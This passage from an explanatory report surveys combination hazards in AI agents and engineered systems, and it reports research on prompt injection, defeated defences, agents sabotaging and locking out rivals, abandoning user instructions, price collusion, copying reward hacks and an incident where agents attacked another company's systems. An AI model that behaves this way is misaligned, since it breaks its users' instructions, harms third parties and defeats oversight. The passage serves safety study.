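The order also depends on how the permissions are packaged. Willison points to a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that supplied all three in one tool, so an inspector could have found the hazard by examining that tool alone. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,520 agent skills from a public registry by capability, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and listed ten combinations of capabilities that a cautious policy might forbid. By their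 labels, 869 skills contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 did not, but 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs among them did when installed together. The most common combination was reading files and sending data out.

Most of these pairs are probably harmless. Wang and colleagues had a person review 200 of the flagged matches, with help from two language models, and estimated that about 18% were real risks. The labels came from searching each skill's text and code for certain patterns, which produces many false alarms.

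In a control test, six models received the same harmful request three times under each of three conditions. They agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills, and 11 of 18 with a pair whose capabilities matched the request. The models had no working tools, so the test measured only their willingness to comply. The combination of skills determines what an agent can do, but in this test it did not make the models more willing to carry out the request.

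Developers have since turned the three-permission idea into products and guidance. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests that could carry private data out. According to Willison, this works because fixed rules enforce the limit, and an attacker's instructions can't change those rules. Malicious instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to review each capability "alone and in combination", and its example of a dangerous pair is access to sensitive data plus the ability to send it out. The pair omits the third permission because the guide tells companies to assume that whatever an agent reads is untrusted.

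Anthropic has tried to keep all three permissions and make the agent resist prompt injection. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that decides which actions to allow without asking the user. In tests by an outside company in July 2026, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in this mode. If the attempts were independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and real attackers can adapt. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 published defences. Against most of them, more than 90% of attacks succeeded, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to limit what an agent can reach.

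Human approval, the fallback in Meta's rule, may be weaker than it sounds. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic reports that auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. A company that relies on a person to make the three permissions safe together needs to test whether that person reads the requests.

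### Protocols joined by a bridge

The same question arises for protocols, the shared rules by which agents exchange messages with tools and each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another. Companies often link two protocols with a bridge, a program that passes information from one to the other.

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) proposes composition safety, the principle that security properties that hold for each protocol alone should still hold when a bridge connects them. Suppose one protocol requires the user's consent before a sensitive action, and another has no consent step. If a bridge can route the action through the second protocol, the agent can carry it out without asking the user. Each protocol may also record its own actions while neither records what happens on the bridge.

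Zheng and Zhang modeled five such combinations in TLA+, a mathematical language for specifying what states a system can be in and how it can move between them. A program then explored every state the models could reach and found violations of 20 of the 21 conditions that should always hold. The worst results were for chains of tool servers, where one server passes requests to another. All five conditions checked for these chains failed.

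Zheng and Zhang report that no analysis of a single protocol could have detected any of the 20 violations. This is not very surprising, because the conditions concern what happens across the connection between protocols, which a model of one protocol does not include. The individual protocols also had flaws. When Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols separately against their security principles, they found 33 violations. Some of the combined failures start with one of these flaws, such as a protocol that does not clean up the output of its tools, and spread across the bridge, which makes them closer to a spreading fault than to an interaction hazard. The consent example is closer to an interaction hazard, provided that nobody required the second protocol to ask for consent when it was used alone.

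The models were small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. Each violation follows from the rules as Zheng and Zhang wrote them down, but they may have misread an ambiguous specification, and they call the findings preliminary. They withheld the full sequences of steps and the tests on working software until developers had time to respond, so the 20 violations show weaknesses in designs rather than confirmed failures in products.

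## What do groups of AI agents do that single agents do not?

AI agents in a group can fight over a task, keep prices high together, copy one another's cheating and outvote a member that has the decisive fact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". A test of one agent will miss all of these problems unless it simulates the other agents.

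The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also from 2025, sorts such failures into miscoordination between agents with shared goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, which is unwanted cooperation. Most of the dynamics it described had not yet appeared at the time. By August 2026, Will Anderson of the same foundation could cite real incidents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson argues there that safety properties often do not carry over from single agents to groups.

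Spera's proof about unsafe unions shows that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe alone. Experiments now show several ways this happens, although some of the reported failures are faults of single agents that the group merely repeats.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model worked on the same program. Each copy had its own virtual computer, and the program, written in Python, was on a fourth. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language and did not mention the other copies. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each.

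Each instruction describes an ordinary job, but no result can satisfy all three. With every model, the agents soon treated the interference as deliberate and began sabotaging one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

The models differed in how the fights ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In some of these runs, one agent first won by force but later reversed this and agreed to a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out, or were still unsettled after four hours.

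Agents can also reach a truce without giving users what they wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language performed best. In one of them, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their instructions. Settling the conflict this way may be sensible, but it meant that the agents decided whose instruction to follow.

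The hazard probably has an interaction order of two, because any two of the instructions conflict, though the experiment used only groups of three. An agent working alone has no other agent to lock out, but its readiness to lock others out is still a property of that agent. A tester could measure it with a scripted rival that keeps undoing the agent's work. An administrator could prevent the conflict by letting only one agent change the program.

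### Fixing prices and failing to share facts

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximize its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, called Bertrand competition, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

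Without a private channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because competition also brings prices together, though collusion keeps them further above cost. In a real market, the agents would belong to different companies, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that some failures between such agents are beyond the reach of any single organization's controls.

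Another of Anthropic's tests asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also knew something the others did not. For example, all four might know the same three points in favour of candidate A, while each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Each agent then sees three points for A and one for B, although the group has four points for B in total.

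Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every trial, so the models could judge the evidence but failed to pool it. An agent with only its own share of the facts would probably also have chosen wrongly, so the group failed to correct an error rather than creating a new one.

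Simply making agents more trusting would not be a safe remedy. In a separate test, an agent relied on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' decisions fell to 62% accuracy, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

### What gets lost when agents divide the work

Splitting up a job among agents can also leave no agent considering whether the whole job is acceptable. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared teams of agents with a single agent running the same model. They used ten consulting tasks, based on conduct that US agencies had punished, and two programming tasks. In each task, a less ethical solution could bring better business results.

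On the consulting tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

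The agents' messages suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

Much of the ethical gap between teams and single agents disappeared with a newer model. With scores rescaled to a 0 to 1 scale, the gap fell from 0.483 with Opus 4.1 to 0.045 with Opus 4.5 on consulting tasks, and from 0.154 to 0.007 on a sepsis treatment task. It stayed at 0.142 on a news recommendation task. Two GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios or none. Teams are therefore not always less ethical than their members, but a good result from one agent does not show that a team will do as well.

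### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also copy misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents therefore failed the test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that gave the wrong answer.

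The study consists of 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round. Vaid fixed the experiments' designs and analyses in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran 16,129 of the agents.

When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

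These figures do not isolate the effect of imitation. The cheats in these teams arose without prompting, perhaps mostly on problems where cheating was easy, so the agents that saw them may have been more likely to cheat anyway. Unlike the lone agents, the team agents had also read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid therefore planted records and changed one feature at a time.

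| What a Luna agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record and no statement about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Only the statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, without the statement | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| A teammate's accepted cheat and the statement | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The statement alone raised cheating from 6% to 44% with no other agent involved, so a test of a single agent could have found this. Seeing an accepted cheat had a larger effect, raising cheating to 81%. The pairwise interaction term for the two is 96 − 44 − 81 + 6 = −23 percentage points. It is negative, as with the two leaking canisters, because each already makes cheating common by itself. The term is approximate because the rows come from two experiments.

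A single accepted cheat also increased cheating by other OpenAI models, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Permission or a working example?

Agents may copy a teammate's accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission, or because the cheat shows them how to pass the test. To distinguish these explanations, Vaid kept the code the same and changed its label. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68% still did. Approval therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat without it, which suggests that the working example matters too.

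Rejecting cheats also gave limited protection when an AI reviewer read the code. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

All 84 agents copied a cheat that the record presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 still copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. A single agent that saves its accepted work in memory could therefore face much the same hazard from the way its own parts combine.

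The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem if the agent stayed in the same conversation. In that case, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so clearing the conversation removed most of the effect.

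Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

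In a control experiment, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty, so being in a large team did not cause the cheating. In another control, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, though they had seen no cheating. Some of the cheating in the networks may therefore have been a response to failure rather than imitation. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

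Warnings worked best when they came early. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12%, compared with 30% without them. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different ranking of models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in 15% to 85% of its submissions, depending on the source agent and the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. So neither study shows that one company's models are generally safer. Hu and colleagues also found that code review let fewer cheats through, though reviewing agents rejected some honest solutions.

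Ideas can spread in a similar way, but the evidence suggests a smaller danger. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, designed messages that encouraged agents to adopt a belief and pass it on. Harmful beliefs spread less readily than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. The messages also did not spread easily to agents that the first carrier could not contact directly.

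### When a majority keeps itself in place

A group can remain committed to an opinion that its members would not choose from an even start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions. At each step, one agent learned which opinion every other agent held, then chose between A and B. It had no memory of earlier steps. The probability of choosing A closely followed this formula:

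P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

- m is the group's current position, from −1 if everyone holds B to 1 if everyone holds A.
- β is the strength of the majority's pull.
- h is the model's own preference for A.
- tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

For example, let β be 2 and h be 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 95% of the group holds B, m is −0.9 and the agent chooses A only 4% of the time. That is less than the 5% who already hold A, so the group stays with B. If h were 0.5 in the same group, a stronger preference for A, the agent would choose A 17% of the time, and support for A would grow until most agents held it.

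More than 60% of the opinion pairs could produce such a trap in Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% in a Gemini model and 30% in a ChatGPT model. Groups fell into the trap only after a lopsided start or a strong push. In one case, a group of 50 agents switched sides after researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and it did not switch back after those 35 left.

The pairs were mostly social and political opinions, so the results show how a majority can persist rather than how often it causes harm. A tester can also use the formula to predict how a whole group will behave without running the whole group, by showing one agent a series of invented majorities and recording its choices.

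### Five reviewers with the same blind spot

Some group failures can happen without any interaction between agents. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in 69% of teams (1 − 0.93¹⁶). The cheating is still a single-agent fault, but a larger team gives it more chances to occur. It becomes an interaction hazard only when one agent's cheating changes what the others do.

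Shared weaknesses can also make a group of reviewers much less useful than it seems. Suppose five AI reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past all five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the reviewers are identical, one error in ten gets past all five, because they all miss the same errors. The second rate is 10,000 times higher, though each reviewer's individual test score is the same in both cases.

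Real models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes.

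Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of errors that two reviewers both miss:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the reviewers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is zero if the misses are independent and one if the reviewers always miss the same errors. In one of the tests, which read each model's judgment from its internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, both would miss the same 4.2% of errors at the first correlation and 3.3% at the second. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%.

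Mixing model families therefore helps less than one might expect. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, mixing lowered the rate at which both models accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more from measuring the pair it plans to use than from knowing whether the two models come from different families.

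Adding reviewers helps little if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about what a sentence implies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

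Human panels scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure of independence across three sets of questions. Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree and counted the majority answer among 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable interpretations.

Even a complete set of pairwise measurements cannot show how often all the members of a panel will fail together. Imagine that three reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 errors, and that every pair has ten misses in common. If those are the same ten errors for every pair, all three reviewers miss them, but if each pair shares a different ten, no error gets past all three. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this limit for any group of three or more and measures its effect with 67 models. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of maths problems, about twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical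 model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Agents that behave alike create an interaction hazard when they compete for a limited resource. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sent jobs to a system with limited capacity, and each began checking for an opening up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A blind spot shared by several reviewers is not an interaction hazard, since each reviewer would miss the error alone. Multiplying their miss rates is still a mistake, because it treats the reviewers as independent.

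### Groups that do better than one agent

Agents can also catch one another's errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budgets. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator that checked the work.

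The benefit of using a team depended on the task. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, a centrally coordinated team performed 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team performed 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, share their findings on a forum and review one another's work. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The coordinated agents used about four times as much computation and could search more of the code. In the parts of the code searched both ways, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same computation. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both found more than either did alone.

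Agents can also cooperate to improve safety without being told to. Bau Lab (2026) reports that one agent noticed a recurring manipulation attempt and warned another, and the two then agreed on a more cautious policy. This is only one case, but it shows that messages between agents can spread caution as well as cheating.

### How realistic are these experiments?

Researchers designed most of these situations to produce trouble. Anthropic gave its agents incompatible instructions, Vaid used tests that a program could pass only by cheating, and Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflicted. The results show what can go wrong and sometimes why, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Anthropic based its experiment with the three languages on behavior from a real deployment, but it does not report how common that behavior was.

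At least one large incident was unplanned. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate, exchanged messages during tests in July 2026, and about 700 attacked another company's systems. In their written reasoning, some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strong this influence was. The agents probably found the message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged behavior that had begun without it. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

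## How can dangerous combinations be listed in advance?

Even a moderately sized system has too many combinations to examine them all. Thirty components form 435 pairs, 4,060 sets of three and about a billion sets in all, and most of these are usually harmless. Anyone listing the dangerous ones therefore needs a way to choose which to examine. They can work through the connections between pairs of components, the commands that people and machines give, or the types of object involved.

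### Tables of pairs

An interface table lists every component on both axes. For each cell, an engineer asks what passes between the two components, such as signals, heat, force or money, and what they share, such as power supplies, roads or staff. The following table is for a simplified robotaxi service.

| | Robotaxis | Remote assistants | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robotaxis** | Share roads, assistants and a wireless network | Exchange requests and answers | Cars read the signals |
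| **Remote assistants** | | Share a queue of requests | No direct link |
| **Traffic lights** | | | Neighbouring lights share a power supply |

The diagonal, where a component is paired with another copy of itself, is easy to leave blank, but it contains two of the facts behind the blocked streets in San Francisco's power cut. Neighbouring lights lose power together, and the cars all depend on the same assistants. No single cell contains the whole problem, so the engineer has to trace it from the lights to the cars, from the cars to the assistants, and back to the waiting cars.

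Examining components in pairs also reveals little about how much of a shared resource is left. To check this, an engineer can add up the demand from all the resource's users at the worst moment and compare the total with its capacity.

A table can only cover the items someone lists in it. The rental company whose anti-theft devices stranded cars on the Washington ferries could have completed a table of every part in the car without finding the problem. If the table had also listed the ferry, the answers to "what passes between them?" would have included the ferry moving the car while its engine is off.

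### What chemists do

Chemical compatibility charts are a well-developed way to list dangerous pairs in advance. A warehouse manager finds one substance in the rows and another in the columns, and the cell where they meet shows whether they can react dangerously. The cell for bleach and ammonia lists chloramine gases, and the cell for bleach and an acid lists chlorine.

Chemists keep these charts manageable by sorting substances into groups that react in similar ways, such as acids or strong oxidizers. A chart of forty groups has only 780 cells for pairs of different groups, however many products the warehouse holds. When a new product arrives, the manager needs to know its group but doesn't have to test it against everything on the shelves.

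An entry in a table of combinations can go out of date, as the catalyst tests did at Shell's plant in Moerdijk. Each entry therefore needs to record the version of the substance tested and the test conditions.

A chart with two axes also cannot show a reaction that needs three substances. Chemistry teachers demonstrate one with iodine and aluminium powder. The dry mixture usually does nothing at room temperature, but a few drops of water start a violent reaction that gives off purple iodine vapour. Water barely reacts with either substance alone, so a chart based on tests of pairs at room temperature could mark all three pairs as compatible.

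A cautious chemist would still mark iodine and aluminium as incompatible, because it is hard to keep all moisture out of a store. This makes the two-way chart safe, but it also rules out some dry mixtures that are harmless. Listing every set of three as well would add 9,880 entries for 40 groups, and someone would have to find out what belongs in each.

### Listing unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis Leveson developed, is organized around commands. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

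1. Name the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two aircraft flying too close together.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone or something might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

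In step 3, analysts consider four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, can fail to give a necessary command, give one that causes a hazard, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply one for too short or too long a time.

Each entry in the list must state the circumstances in which a command is dangerous. An aircraft's automatic brakes should engage on landing, but the same command during take-off could leave the aircraft too slow to fly, so the entry should read "the system applies the brakes during a normal take-off" rather than just "the system applies the brakes". The circumstances can include what another controller is doing, so the list can also cover dangerous combinations of commands.

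### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane approached each other at right angles near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both were at 36,000 feet, in airspace managed by a control centre in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, an onboard system that warns crews of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that their instructions don't conflict.

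The table follows the timeline in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend, and TCAS tells it to climb | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and it does so |
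| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died. The BFU found no technical defect in either aircraft and no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out the instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was "guiding us down".

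Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision by itself. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the controller had said nothing, BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS and climbed. Since the aircraft were in danger both with neither instruction and with both, the interaction term in the notation used for pairs of components is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, the highest possible value for a pair. The two safety measures defeated each other, but this is not strictly an interaction hazard, because the aircraft were already on a collision course without any instruction.

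Ordinary failures also contributed. The Zurich controller didn't know that engineers' work on the radar system that night had disabled his screen's warning of converging aircraft. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but couldn't get through because the main telephone lines were out of service and the backup system had a fault.

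Zurich's controller was also working alone, at two workstations and on two radio frequencies, while his colleague rested. Managers had tolerated this practice for years. He was trying to arrange another aircraft's landing when he should have been separating these two. When he repeated his instruction, he also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, but it was to their left.

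### What STPA would have listed

The accident gives an example of each kind of unsafe control action.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The controller gives no instruction while there is still time to keep the aircraft the required distance apart |
| A command causes a hazard | The controller tells one crew to descend while TCAS is telling the other to descend |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller first tells a crew to descend 43 seconds before the aircraft meet |
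| An action stops too soon or continues too long | A crew keeps descending after TCAS has told it to climb |

The second row shows the dangerous combination. Two crews at the same height can each climb, stay level or descend, which makes nine combinations. In three of these, both crews do the same thing and the aircraft remain at the same height as each other. For either crew, each manoeuvre is dangerous in one combination and safe in two, so an analyst cannot tell whether "descend" is safe without considering the other aircraft.

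Step 4 is to work out why the controller might give such an instruction. The control structure shows the main reason, which is that he and TCAS both instructed the crews, but he received no automatic report of TCAS's instructions. He relied on the crews to tell him by radio. The Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after TCAS gave them its instruction, but two people spoke at once and a call on his other frequency drowned out the rest of the message.

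Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied STPA to TCAS and listed this conflict as a coordination problem, where two controllers influence the same thing without either knowing what the other is doing. TCAS's designers had recognized that the missing information might cause trouble but left it out for technical reasons. One solution is to require crews to follow TCAS even when air traffic control contradicts it. BFU recommended this three months after the accident because the existing rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority, although the rules also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS instructions.

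Leveson points out that the new rule adds an entry to the list, since a crew might not follow it. Analysts then have to ask why a crew might not, and they may find that crews need different training or a clearer manual.

STPA does not find every combination automatically. Baumgart and Punnekkat applied it to driverless vehicles at a quarry, where a central system normally directs the fleet but an operator can take over one vehicle by remote control. They found 15 unsafe control actions in this takeover procedure alone. One was a message that switches a vehicle to remote control without a request, which could leave the vehicle moving without anyone in charge.

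In their guide *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat say that STPA examines one control action at a time, which makes it impossible to find hazards that need several actions. That is too strong, since the circumstances of one action can include another, as they did at Überlingen, but the analyst has to think of the other action. The basic method also doesn't track whether the machines agree about the current situation, such as which one controls a vehicle. Baumgart and Punnekkat therefore propose adding a formal model of each machine's states. Other researchers have extended STPA to go through combinations of commands systematically, including gaps and overlaps in authority.

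Leveson and Thomas also acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how fire would spread between them. No commands pass between bleach and ammonia, so a chemical chart is more likely than a control diagram to reveal the danger of mixing them.

### Starting with broken parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from individual components. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, such as a valve sticking open, and work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. According to Leveson, a version that also ranks failures by severity identified about 5,000 critical items on the Space Shuttle. The failure of any of these items could destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew, either by itself or if the backup failed too.

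At Überlingen, an FMEA of the control centre could have found the dangers of a faulty telephone line or a missing radar warning. It would have been less likely to find the conflicting instructions, because they could occur while the controller's radio and TCAS were both working. An analyst could list "the controller gives the wrong instruction" as a failure, but whether his instruction was wrong depended on which instruction the other crew received from TCAS.

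Fault tree analysis, another traditional method, does list combinations. Engineers start with an accident and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, uses an early example in which a hot-water tank bursts. The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails to open and a fault in the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve keeps the heating on.

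The tree therefore has three smallest combinations, each of which pairs the relief valve with one of the other three parts. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. They resemble minimal unsafe sets, but the items in a traditional fault tree are failures, while a minimal unsafe set can consist entirely of working parts. The relief valve appears in all three cut sets, so improving it would help against all of them.

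Thomas criticizes fault trees for giving analysts little guidance on what to include. Analysts often stop when the causes become complicated, which is where the less obvious dangers are likely to be. One published tree for aircraft collisions includes a missing conflict alert but leaves out an alert that the controller doesn't notice, as at Überlingen, where nobody noticed the audible alert.

### Does STPA find more?

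Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons are more informative.

Leveson compared her own analysis of TCAS with a detailed fault tree by MITRE, a US research organization. The tree had nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, a near collision in mid-air, but it did not include the factors that led to the Überlingen accident. Some branches ended with a note that the analysts had stopped because the fault seemed to depend on human factors. Leveson continued past such points and asked, for example, what misleading information a pilot might have received. She warns that hindsight may have influenced her result, since she already knew about the accident.

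In a controlled experiment published in 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students use STPA, FMEA and fault trees on three systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance). The students found more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. They considered the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Experienced engineers might have worked faster, so the experiment doesn't establish how long STPA takes in industry, but it is evidence against the claim that STPA always takes less time.

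In a 2019 case study, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and obtained similar results. This is plausible for such a system because an engineer doing an FMEA can ask what happens if a warning is missing, late or wrong, which is much like step 3 of STPA. The advantage of STPA is probably larger when several people or machines can command the same thing, as over Überlingen, but these two studies did not isolate that factor.

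### Rules about types of object

A robot arm can safely carry a cup of water or move above a laptop, but if it does both at once, a spill could destroy the laptop. Lukas Brunke and colleagues used this example in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2025). An ordinary collision filter would allow the movement because the cup never touches the laptop.

A semantic safety filter takes account of what objects are. The robot uses cameras to build a three-dimensional map that labels each object. A large language model uses the labels to suggest unsafe relationships, such as "cup of water above laptop". The filter turns each relationship into a region that an object must not enter, such as the space above the laptop for the cup. It enforces these limits with barrier functions, which can also be used to keep robots apart. Researchers demonstrated the filter on a real robot in a kitchen.

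A language model can suggest rules for objects that no engineer has considered, but it may also miss a rule or suggest two that conflict. Wu and colleagues note that filters of this kind do not establish whether their rules are complete and consistent. In their own system, OntoCBF, people write a small set of general rules, and a program uses logic to derive specific rules from them. This written description, called an ontology, defines types of object, the relations between them, and the distances they must keep.

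Suppose a new kind of drone, a LightDrone, picks up a container of chemicals in the simulated warehouse while a person is nearby. Nobody has written a rule for a LightDrone carrying chemicals, but the program can work one out:

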